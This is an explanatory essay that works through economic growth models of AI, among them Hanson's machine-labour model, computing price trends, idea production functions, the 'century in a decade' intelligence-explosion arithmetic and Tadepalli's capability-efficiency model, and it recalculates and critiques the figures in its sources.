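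Surveys of AI adoption don't settle how large an acceleration to assume, partly because they define adoption differently. In late 2025, Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* reported that 37% of companies were using AI, according to a Goldman Sachs survey of its bankers about their clients. The Census Bureau's estimate was 10%. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported that the Census figure had reached a quarter of businesses by December 2026. A firm may count as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or a whole department depends on it.

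Hulten's theorem requires the share of tasks, not of firms. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the share of work tasks assisted by AI at 5.7% at the end of 2025. If those tasks made up 5.7% of GDP and AI cut their cost by Acemoglu's 14.4%, TFP would already be 0.8% higher. That would exceed Acemoglu's estimate for the whole decade, although "assisted" may mean that AI did only a small part of the task. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, the gain would be less than 0.3 percentage points a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

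According to Fortune, Goldman Sachs found that AI had no meaningful effect on productivity across the economy as of March 2026, but that it produced gains of about 30% in two areas of work. The lack of an economy-wide effect so far is weak evidence against a large effect later, because firms often have to reorganise before a new technology raises their productivity. Acemoglu cites research suggesting that this delay could last twenty years or more for digital technologies.

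### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI's capabilities have mostly been too low. In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

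Forecasters did better over shorter periods. The research organisation Epoch AI found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were about right on FrontierMath and fairly close on most other tests. The main exception was a cybersecurity test, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low.

This record is a reason to raise some of the models' inputs. Estimates based on the language models of 2023 probably understate the share of tasks that AI can now do and the time it saves. Acemoglu also left out AI's effect on science because large advances seemed unlikely within ten years. That omission is harder to defend now, although a mathematical proof does not by itself raise GDP.

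Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect from AI on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none, so the record does not show that forecasts of economic growth were too low. Forecasts of AI revenue, which is closer to economic output than test scores are, have a mixed record. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies may prove too high.

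Better capabilities also affect only part of the calculation. Doubling both the share of exposed tasks and the labour saving in Acemoglu's estimate gives a TFP gain of 2.7% over ten years, still less than 0.3 percentage points a year. If firms also used AI for 60% of the exposed tasks instead of 23%, the gain would be 6.9%, or about 0.7 points a year.

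## Speeding up efficiency gains in computing alone

Estimates based on AI's savings on existing tasks put its contribution to TFP growth at no more than about one percentage point a year. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson models computers as a kind of capital whose price falls much faster than the price of everything else. In his model, growth rises tenfold when computers eventually become able to do people's jobs, even if they improve no faster than they already do.

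### The production function and the growth formula

Hanson splits capital into computers (M) and everything else (K), which includes education and training:

Y = A × L^s_L × K^s_K × M^s_M

The exponents are the shares of labour (0.25), other capital (0.5) and computers (0.02). They add up to 0.77, not 1, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. The missing 0.23 acts like the share of a fixed resource such as land.

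The growth formula follows in four steps:

1. Output growth, g, equals the growth of A plus the growth of each input multiplied by its share.
2. In steady growth with a constant interest rate, other capital grows as fast as output.
3. Computers earn a constant share of output, so their total value also grows at g. If their price falls at rate d, their number must grow at g + d.
4. Substituting these into step 1 and solving for g gives the formula below, where g_A is the growth of general technology and n is population growth.

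g = (g_A + s_L × n + s_M × d) ÷ (1 − s_K − s_M)

### What changes when machines can replace people

At first, machines able to do human work cost too much to build. The owner of a computer has to earn back the interest on its price plus the value it loses as newer ones get cheaper. If interest is 6% a year and computer prices halve every two years, these two costs total about 41% of the price each year. A machine that could replace a worker paid $50,000 a year would be worth buying once its price fell to about $123,000.

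From then on, labour consists of people plus machines. The number of machines can grow as fast as people choose to build them, so human population growth no longer matters much. In the formula, labour's 0.25 now applies to an input whose price keeps falling, rather than one that grows 1.5% a year.

The next table works through Hanson's numbers, with 1% growth in general technology. The last column assumes that some jobs remain exclusively human, perhaps because customers attach status to being served by a person.

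| | Before the switch | Machines do all jobs | Human-only jobs keep a share of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human labour | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Share of computers | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| General technology, points | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Population growth × its share, points | 0.38 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Fall in computer prices × its share, points | 0.69 | 9.36 | 7.62 |
| Total, points | 2.07 | 10.36 | 8.70 |
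| Divided by | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Growth of output a year | 4.3% | 45% | 31% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |

The total rises fivefold and the divisor roughly halves, so growth rises about tenfold. Most of the change comes from cheaper computers, which contribute 0.69 points before the switch and 9.36 after it. A modeller would have to add almost nine points to TFP growth to get the same effect. The 45% is an instantaneous rate, which compounds to 57% over a year.

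### How sensitive the result is

Hanson also raises all three shares by 20%, while reducing general technology growth to keep the starting rate about the same. The doubling time after the switch then falls to less than six months. If the shares added up to one, as in the textbook production function, the divisor would be zero and growth would keep accelerating. Hanson describes the lower shares as conservative.

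Software could weaken the result. In a later version of the model, machines need both hardware and software, and only hardware gets cheaper especially fast. If half of labour's share went to hardware and half to software that cost as much to produce as ordinary capital, the formula would give growth of 26% instead of 45%.

All these calculations also assume that computers keep their share of output however cheap they become. Jones and Tonetti drop that assumption in their model of fast-improving machines.

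The switch can be gradual. Hanson ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than computers, and lets computers take over jobs in order, starting with those where people's advantage is smallest. Suppose people's relative advantage is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job one quarter of the way up. For computers to go from a quarter of the jobs to three quarters, output per person divided by the cost of using a computer has to rise ninefold. Hanson calculates that this would take four years if computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew 22% a year. If output per person grew at a more familiar 2%, it would take about six years.

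### When technology improves with experience

In Hanson's endogenous variant, general technology improves as output accumulates, and computers get cheaper as people accumulate experience of using them. Population growth is then the only outside source of growth:

g = s_L × n ÷ (1 − s_K − φ − s_M ÷ (1 − ψ))

φ measures how strongly general technology responds to experience, and ψ does the same for computer prices. Hanson sets them at 0.23 and 0.89 to reproduce the 16-year doubling time.

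Dividing by 1 − ψ multiplies the computer share by about nine, so moving 0.01 of output from human labour to computers reduces the formula's full divisor by about 0.09. That divisor starts at about 0.09. Lowering the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 therefore leaves it barely above zero, which gives the 13-month doubling time. At a human share of 0.24, the divisor is negative, so the formula no longer applies and growth accelerates without settling at any rate.

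This fragility arises because Hanson chose the two values by assuming that all technological progress comes from experience, so that computer prices fall 46% each time accumulated use doubles. If some of the fall came from research that would have happened anyway, ψ would be lower and the economy would be further from runaway growth. The variant supports the importance of feedback more strongly than it supports the prediction that a shift of one percentage point would set off runaway growth.

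### Wages and income per machine

Before the switch, wages rise with output per person, by 2.8% a year in Hanson's example. Afterwards, an employer can choose between a person and a machine, so a person can earn no more than the machine costs to use. If the interest rate is constant, that cost falls as fast as computer prices, so wages halve every two years. A job that paid $50,000 at the switch would pay $25,000 two years later and about $1,600 after ten years. Hanson notes that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive.

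Output doubles every 18 months, but the number of machine intelligences doubles about every ten months, so each one produces less and its income falls rapidly. Hanson compares this with Malthus's theory, in which population grows until it uses up any gain in income. Lenders or owners finance each new machine and collect the return from its wages.

People who own a constant fraction of all capital, including machines, can still become much richer. Output per person rises about 44% a year in the example, but someone who owns no capital and lives on wages gets none of that gain.

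If jobs that only humans can do keep a constant 5% share of output, wages eventually rise almost as fast as output, by about 30% a year. Wages can also keep rising if people's advantage in the remaining jobs grows quickly enough, and without limit, as machines move up the ranking of jobs.

### Testing the assumptions

Hanson assumes that capital never wears out. Steady wear would delay the switch without changing the growth rate that follows. If machines lost 20% of their working capacity each year, the price of a machine that replaces a $50,000 worker would have to fall to about $82,000 instead of $123,000, which would take 14 months longer at the assumed rate of price decline.

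A bigger problem is that the interest rate can't be the same before and after the switch, although the formula is valid if the rate is constant within each period. In one case Hanson gives, investors' satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their consumption, so they demand interest equal to their impatience plus the growth rate of their consumption. With impatience of 2% a year, interest would rise from about 6% to 47%. If it stayed at 6%, firms would want so much capital that expanding it by 45% a year would take more than three times the economy's output.

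Even at 47%, people would have to invest about 74% of output, up from 36% before the switch, counting education as investment. Higher interest rates also make capital scarcer, which in Hanson's equations delays the fast-growth path by about eleven and a half years. Growth would therefore build up over a decade or more.

Hanson also assumes that people can produce any amount of capital instantly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), companies need about two years to build a one-gigawatt data centre, which uses roughly as much power as a million American homes. In Hanson's example, computers paid for at the start of such a project would lose half their value before they did any work. If all new capital took two years to build, this would delay the fast-growth path by nearly nine more years.

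These three corrections change the timing and level of output but not its eventual growth rate. The acceleration would disappear, however, if computer prices stopped falling. If they stopped after machines had taken every job, growth would be 1% divided by 0.23, or 4.3%, which is coincidentally the rate Hanson starts from.

### How fast computing prices fall now

Hanson's assumed price decline means a dollar buys 41% more computing each year. AI chips have improved at a similar rate. Epoch AI divides the total computing performance of the chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. Between 2023 and 2025, performance per dollar rose about 49% a year after inflation, with an uncertainty range of 36–66%. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled over a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

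*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, with data on 102 of Nvidia's data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. For calculations with 16-bit numbers, which are common in AI, performance per dollar rose 40.8% a year, almost exactly Hanson's rate. For more precise 32-bit numbers, it rose 31.3% a year. Memory capacity per dollar rose only 9% a year. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the real gains were somewhat larger.

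Consumer computer prices have fallen much more slowly. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index for computers, peripherals and smart home assistants fell from 155 in January 2005 to 35 in May 2026. That is a fall of just under 7% a year, so a dollar bought about 7% more each year.

The next table puts each rate into Hanson's formula and leaves his other values unchanged.

| Measure of computing prices | Gain per dollar, a year | Growth if machines do all jobs | Doubling time | Growth with a human-only share of 0.05 | Doubling time |
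|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's assumption | 41% | 45% | 1.5 years | 31% | 2.2 years |
| AI chips sold, 2023–25 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 51% | 1.4 years | 35% | 2.0 years |
| 16-bit performance, 2007–25 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 40.8% | 45% | 1.6 years | 31% | 2.3 years |
| 32-bit performance, 2007–25 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 31.3% | 36% | 1.9 years | 25% | 2.7 years |
| Memory capacity, 2007–25 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 9% | 14% | 4.8 years | 11% | 6.5 years |
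| Consumer computers, 2005–26 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 7% | 13% | 5.5 years | 9% | 7.4 years |

Epoch AI's range of 36–66% corresponds to growth of 40–64% if machines do all jobs. Whether efficiency is measured by processing or memory makes a larger difference. A machine worker needs both, and Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can move data in and out of memory, may become a bottleneck. The performance figures are also theoretical maximums that real workloads often don't reach.

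The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen faster than any of these. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even a threefold annual fall would imply that output doubles roughly every six months. But the formula applies only if the decline continues at the same rate indefinitely, and a few years of rapidly falling prices for tasks AI has only recently mastered are weak evidence that it will.

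Some computing prices rose sharply in 2026. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, was 369% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% higher (TechRadar, *Memory price skyrockets*). The average price was therefore about four and a half times as high. TechSpot's *Memory prices have erased 20 years of progress in a single year* (2026) reports the computer scientist Daniel Lemire's conclusion that the increase had undone two decades of falling prices. Samsung's finance chief expects supply to stay tight through 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026).

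Consumers also paid more, as the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics index for computers rose 8.5% between June and September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) reports that the increase continued into October and that analysts attributed part of the rise in electronics prices to AI demand.

A shortage like this cannot occur in Hanson's model, because producers meet any demand at once and the price always equals the cost of production. The shortage may be temporary. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of AI computing power in late 2026. Still, the shortage suggests that a rush to build machine workers could raise the price of the inputs they need, just when the model assumes those prices keep falling.

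### The projection for 2025

The formula cannot be used to predict when machines will become cheap enough to replace people, so Hanson took a date from a separate extrapolation of the history of world growth. Its median prediction was that around 2025 the world economy would start doubling every one to two years, which means growing 41–100% a year, though he stressed that the uncertainty was large. He also noted that if past trends continued, hardware as powerful as a human brain would become cheap in roughly 2025.

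In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson describes the same September 1998 extrapolation less precisely, saying that the move to fast growth might come within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In a different paper three months earlier, he had put such a move about 150 years away. Two such different forecasts in the same year suggest that historical growth data are little help in predicting the timing.

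The acceleration did not happen in 2025. World output has recently grown about 3% a year, which would double it in a little over 23 years, and American business output grew 2.6% in 2025. Hanson's starting rate of 4.3% was too high, but this hardly affects the result. If slower general technology growth lowers the starting rate to 3%, growth after the switch is still 42%.

The assumption about computing prices held up well for AI chips, but machines had not replaced human labour on a large scale by 2025. Todd estimated that AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of that year. Even if machines had fully taken over that share of labour, growth under Hanson's formula would be only 5.5% instead of 4.3%.

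## Letting research determine how fast efficiency improves

Hanson's main model fixes the improvement of general technology at 1% a year. A semi-endogenous model instead calculates the rate from the amount of research, using an idea production function:

growth of A = c × S^lambda × A^(−beta)

S is research effort, measured in equivalent human researchers, and c is a constant that the modeller sets to match today's growth. To represent smarter machines, the modeller raises S and lets the equation determine how much faster efficiency improves.

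The two exponents represent different kinds of diminishing returns. Lambda allows for duplication, which happens when some people doing research at the same time repeat each other's work. If lambda is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress. If lambda is 0.75, doubling effort raises the rate by only 68%, and a hundredfold increase in effort raises it about 32-fold.

Beta, which also appears in DICE-AI, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. Adding researchers gradually may reduce duplication, but it does not change beta, because beta depends on how much people have already discovered.

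### Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate beta by comparing progress with the research behind it. They measure research effort as the number of researchers that research spending could have hired, dividing the spending by the wages of highly educated workers. For the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth has fallen by nearly half. Each researcher therefore contributes about a fortieth as much to the growth rate as in the 1930s.

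They find a similar decline in most of the narrower fields they examine. Where the table gives a range, they used two measures of research spending.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in progress per researcher | beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
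| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Listed companies, by sales | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Chips have a low beta even though progress per researcher fell quickly. Research effort on chips grew very fast, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as much of it in 2014 as in 1971. But the number of transistors had risen about three-million-fold by then, so each doubling made the next one only slightly harder. Projecting efficiency across the whole economy requires the economy-wide beta, which is much higher.

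The economy-wide figures include growth from new products as well as old ones, which largely answers the objection that people keep inventing new technologies as existing ones run out of easy improvements. An OECD essay on the debate found considerable agreement that steady percentage gains have required more and more research. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds support, reporting that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged.

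The cause of the decline in research productivity is less certain, and Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the usual explanation. Bloom and colleagues mention two alternatives. Established firms may do more research just to protect their market position, and governments may have neglected basic science. If either explains much of the decline, the measured beta is too high for a projection about AI, because AI systems doing research on better-chosen problems would not face the same obstacle.

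Lambda is harder to measure. Bloom and colleagues set it to 1 in their main estimates, partly because dividing research spending by wages already counts a less talented, lower-paid researcher as less than a full one. They also try 0.75, which lowers the estimated economy-wide decline in progress per researcher from 5.3% to 4.1% a year. If duplication explains part of the decline, ideas getting harder to find explains less of it, so a lower lambda implies a lower beta. With lambda at 0.75, a later economy-wide estimate of beta drops from 3.1 to 2.4. A modeller should therefore take both values from the same estimate.

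### The steady-state rule

For A to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the idea production function has to stay constant. S^lambda must therefore grow exactly as fast as A^beta:

lambda × growth of S = beta × growth of A

Dividing by beta gives the steady-state rule:

growth of A = lambda × growth of S ÷ beta

With lambda at 0.75, beta at 2.4 and research effort growing 4% a year, efficiency grows 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. This is close to the historical rate for the United States.

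The rule includes only the growth rate of research effort, not its amount. If research effort stopped growing, efficiency would still improve, but more and more slowly. The growth rate of efficiency would halve in 33 years.

### Why a one-time increase in research wears off

If the number of researchers doubles overnight and then goes back to growing 4% a year, efficiency growth jumps from 1.25% to 2.1% a year. The faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so efficiency growth then slows towards 1.25%.

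| Years after the doubling | Growth of A, a year | A compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | same |
| 10 | 1.8% | 7% higher |
| 25 | 1.5% | 14% higher |
| 50 | 1.4% | 19% higher |
| Long run | 1.25% | 24% higher |

The doubling is a level effect, equal in the end to about 17 years of ordinary progress.

A very large one-time increase in research can still greatly speed up progress for a decade. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, about 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, and highly capable AI would, at a guess, increase the world's innovative effort more than 100-fold. In this model, a sudden hundredfold increase would raise efficiency growth to about 40% a year. Growth would fall to 4.4% after ten years, but by then efficiency would have improved as much as it would in 83 years at the old rate.

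### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use the same equation and parameters to ask what it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. They conclude that research effort would have to rise 600-fold or more over the decade. Solving the equation directly gives a different figure:

1. A century of growth at 1.25% a year multiplies A by about 3.5.
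2. A^2.4 therefore has to rise about 20-fold.
3. With research effort fixed at today's level, A^2.4 would rise each year by 3% of its starting value, since 2.4 × 1.25% is 3%. The whole increase would take 636 years.
4. To do it in ten years, S^0.75 has to average about 64 times its present value.
5. If research effort grows at a constant rate r from today's level, the average reaches 64 when (e^(7.5r) − 1) ÷ 7.5r = 64. The solution is r = 0.79, which means that effort grows 121% a year and ends the decade about 2,700 times as high as it began.

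A footnote explains how MacAskill and Moorhouse reach their lower figure. They raise research effort 21.5-fold, which immediately makes progress ten times as fast. Effort then has to grow 40% a year to keep progress at that speed. They multiply 21.5 by ten years of that growth (1.4^10, or about 29) and get 620.

This differs from 2,700 for two reasons. First, the steady-state rule uses continuous growth rates, and continuous growth of 40% a year multiplies effort by 55 in ten years, rather than the 29 that annual compounding gives. With that correction, the same path ends at about 1,180 times today's effort. Second, this path starts with a jump in effort. If effort instead builds up smoothly from today's level, the early years contribute little, so effort has to rise much further by the end.

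MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that the jump lowers their result. They say a numerical solution gives growth in effort of around 100% a year, which would raise effort 1,024-fold over ten years. But in continuous time, doubling effort every year for ten years produces only 81 years of progress. Calculating in yearly steps, with each year's final level of effort, gives about 93 years, so coarse time steps may explain their answer.

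The required increase depends heavily on when the research happens. All three paths in the next table produce exactly a century of progress.

| Path of research effort | Effort after ten years, compared with today | Total research over the decade, in years of today's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate jump, then constant | 254 times | 2,540 |
| Immediate 21.5-fold jump, then 40% continuous growth | 1,180 times | 2,890 |
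| Constant growth from today's level | 2,700 times | 3,460 |

The final level of research effort differs more than tenfold between the paths, but total research differs by only about a third. A steady workforce needs the least total research because it duplicates the least work. The figure of "600-fold or more" is therefore too low for smooth growth but too high for a sudden jump.

### How fast AI research effort might grow

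MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution. Their decade begins when AI systems together contribute as much as all human researchers, which they think is likely to happen within twenty years of their writing in 2025. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year in early 2025, from two sources:

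- **More efficient models.** The cost of running a model at a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. For example, a level of performance that cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in late 2022 cost about $0.04 less than three years later.
- **More computing power.** The amount available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year.

They expect slower growth after AI matches human researchers. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer increase the computing power they use to train models. Better algorithms still improve efficiency 10,000-fold over the decade, and the computing power for running models grows 1,000-fold. Together these raise AI research effort ten million-fold, or about fivefold a year. In their aggressive scenario, where AI also speeds up its own improvement, effort grows 25-fold a year, or about 100 trillion-fold over the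 decade.

They calculate that the conservative scenario would multiply efficiency by about 50, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress. The continuous solution gives about 33-fold, or 280 years. The aggressive scenario gives about 660 years. It increases research effort 100 trillion-fold, compared with ten million-fold in the conservative scenario, but only slightly more than doubles the years of progress because ideas keep getting harder to find.

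The conservative scenario may also overstate how many AI researchers better algorithms would provide. It assumes that a tenfold improvement in training efficiency allows ten times as many copies of a model to run. But according to one of the paper's footnotes, which draws on research on model size, halving the cost of running a model takes a fourfold improvement in training efficiency. By that reasoning, the 10,000-fold gain from algorithms would support only 100 times as many copies, and AI research effort would rise 100,000-fold instead of ten million-fold. That would still produce about 175 years of progress in the decade. The fall in prices supports the scenario's assumption, although prices also reflect cheaper hardware and competition.

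### Allowing for experiments and equipment

The calculation so far includes only the thinking involved in research. Researchers also need laboratories, equipment and people to run experiments, and some experiments take a fixed amount of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by requiring another tenfold increase in research effort, which raises their rounded requirement from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

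They give several reasons for thinking that physical limits would not prevent a century of progress:

- Overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics or computational biology could make up for slow ones in drug development.
- AI researchers could reuse existing data and replace some experiments with simulations.
- They could also spend enormous effort on designing the most informative experiments.

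The first argument has a weakness, acknowledged in a footnote to the paper. When productivity in a sector rises quickly, the sector can shrink as a share of the economy, so later advances there add less to overall growth.

The tenfold allowance comes from a version of the model that splits research effort into thinking (C) and physical inputs (P):

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of American research spending. If physical inputs stay fixed, immediately making progress ten times as fast takes 80 times as much thinking instead of 21.5 times. The requirement is 3.7 times larger, so tenfold looks generous.

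However, the factor of 3.7 covers only the initial jump. Thinking also has to grow faster over the rest of the decade to make up for equipment that does not grow. On a smooth path, the total required increase in thinking rises by a factor of 30, from 2,700-fold to about 81,000-fold. The conservative scenario still exceeds this, producing about 170 years of progress with fixed equipment. With only the 100,000-fold increase implied by the footnote on model size, progress falls to about 103 years, which leaves almost no margin.

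MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a much larger margin, partly because their figures are inconsistent. When they compare the requirement with their projections, they give the conservative increase as ten billion-fold, which is a thousand times the figure in their own table. The formula for S is also optimistic in one respect, because it lets more thinking substitute for missing equipment without limit.

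### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows how the result depends on the parameters. The middle column assumes research effort grows at a constant rate from today's level. The last column uses the conservative scenario's ten-million-fold increase and gives progress as the number of years it would take at 1.25% growth.

| Assumption | Increase in effort needed for a century in a decade | Progress in the conservative scenario |
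|---|---|---|
| Lambda 0.75, beta 2.4 | 2,700-fold | 280 years |
| No duplication (lambda 1, beta 3.2) | 910-fold | 310 years |
| More duplication (lambda 0.5, beta 1.6) | 27,000-fold | 220 years |
| Higher beta (lambda 0.75, beta 3.1) | 7,600-fold | 220 years |
| Much higher beta (lambda 0.75, beta 5) | 140,000-fold | 150 years |
| Logarithmic returns, ideas not getting harder | 26 billion-fold | 70 years |
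| Logarithmic returns, beta 2.4 | over 10^72-fold | 38 years |

In the second and third rows, beta changes along with lambda so that steady growth stays at 1.25%. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research suggesting that about half of what looks like duplication is a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expands. The average ability of AI researchers would not fall in this way, so lambda could be closer to 1 for them.

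Raising beta alone makes the target harder to reach, but it also lowers the baseline growth rate. With beta at 3.1 and lambda still at 0.75, research effort growing 4% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 0.97% a year, down from 1.25%. If a "century" meant a hundred years at that slower rate, the required increase would again be 2,700-fold.

Logarithmic returns make the largest difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider them in a footnote, to represent research that depends on experiments done one after another. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. They set the formula so that a small increase in today's effort has the same effect as in their main model, and assume that ideas do not get harder to find. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13-fold. They concede that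 the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear" with logarithmic returns.

The case is weaker than that comparison suggests, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. It averages about seven times today's rate, so the decade produces 70 years of progress. If ideas also get harder to find, the decade produces 38 years of progress, and even the aggressive scenario produces only 53.

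However, the logarithmic formula cannot be right at every level of research effort. It implies that progress would stop if research effort fell to about a quarter of today's level, yet efficiency grew steadily in the mid-twentieth century with far less research than that. The formula may still be a better description of growth at extremely high levels of research effort. The historical data are too limited to settle this, because they cover a 23-fold increase over about eighty years, while the conservative scenario involves a ten-million-fold increase in ten years.

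## Whether a smarter machine can be counted as more machines

A ten-million-fold increase in research effort is meaningful only if modellers can count AI systems in units of human researchers. This assumes that one smarter mind is equivalent to some number of less smart ones.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a simple version of the calculation. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Twenty million matches the number of people who work in research and development worldwide. However, the calculation measures only how much text the machines could produce, and it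 separately assumes that they are as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's models.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put quality into the count directly:

effective researchers = number of copies × capability^γ

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, and estimate γ at 0.15–0.3. Scoring one point higher is then equivalent to running 16–35% more copies of a model. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so one copy would be worth between 11 and about 120 copies of the older model. They warn that the estimate of γ is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks. They also say researchers understand the returns to intelligence poorly.

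More copies of a weaker model can make up for its lower ability on some tasks but not others. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and people can easily check its answers, 69 independent attempts give it about a 50% chance of solving it at least once. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

### Four changes in one number

"Smarter" AI can mean four different changes, and each enters a growth model differently.

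Extra copies of a machine raise research effort, S, in the idea production function. Because copies duplicate some of each other's work, ten times as many make progress only 5.6 times as fast when lambda is 0.75.

If every researcher thinks ten times as fast and experiments speed up equally, a decade of research takes a year. This adds no duplicated work, so the modeller should multiply the whole rate of progress by ten instead of raising S. The gain is smaller if experiments don't speed up. For example, if a fifth of each research cycle is spent waiting for results, thinking ten times as fast makes research about 3.6 times as fast, and even instant thinking could make it only five times as fast.

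When each task needs less computing power, the same chips can run more copies, which has the same effect on S as buying more chips. But the gain comes from research, which matters when AI does the research.

If a smarter machine can do tasks that machines couldn't do before, it changes which work still depends on people. No single multiplier for S can represent this, because the benefit depends on how much work remains for people and how much that work slows the rest.

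### Tadepalli's model

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models the last two changes. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform at all. Compute efficiency is the work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform.

Tadepalli objects to the usual approach of treating research effort as a single quantity. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same reasoning applies to copies of a weak AI model.

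The model has three main equations, in which Q is the level of AI technology and R is research output:

growth of Q = c × R^lambda × Q^(−beta)

capability = 1 − Q^(−μ)

compute efficiency = b × Q^η

The first is the idea production function applied to AI itself, so its beta describes AI research, not the whole economy. In the second, μ sets how quickly improvements in AI shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. In the third, η sets how quickly AI gets cheaper to run. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed.

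Research output depends on all the tasks together, and a surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. The parameter σ measures how well one task can substitute for another, from 0 (not at all) towards 1. Tadepalli uses 0.61. The next table uses the model's formula with that value to show research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone.

| AI labour, compared with the human workforce | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
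|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 10,000 times | 5.9 | 315 | 7,800 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, increasing AI labour from 100 to 10,000 times the human workforce raises output only from 5.5 to 5.9, because the tasks left to people limit output. When AI labour is ten times the human workforce, extending AI from 90% of tasks to 99% does not raise output, because the same computing power has to cover more work. If all labour were interchangeable, as the usual approach assumes, AI labour of 10, 100 or 10,000 times the human workforce would give output of 11, 101 or about 10,000, whatever share of tasks AI could do.

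AI progress therefore keeps accelerating without more chips or people only if both quantities improve fast enough. Each time cumulative research doubles, compute efficiency must more than double. So must the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research output, shown in the table's bottom row. Tadepalli calls the number of doublings gained in each case a return:

efficiency return = lambda × η ÷ beta

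capability return = lambda × μ ÷ ((1 − σ) × beta)

Both must exceed 1, and in the long run the lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

The model only partly removes the problem of the first-year students. Within a single task, Tadepalli still treats better work as equivalent to more work, so an AI system with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue counts only as more efficient. Tadepalli finds this assumption easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole.

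### Inferring capability from the length of tasks

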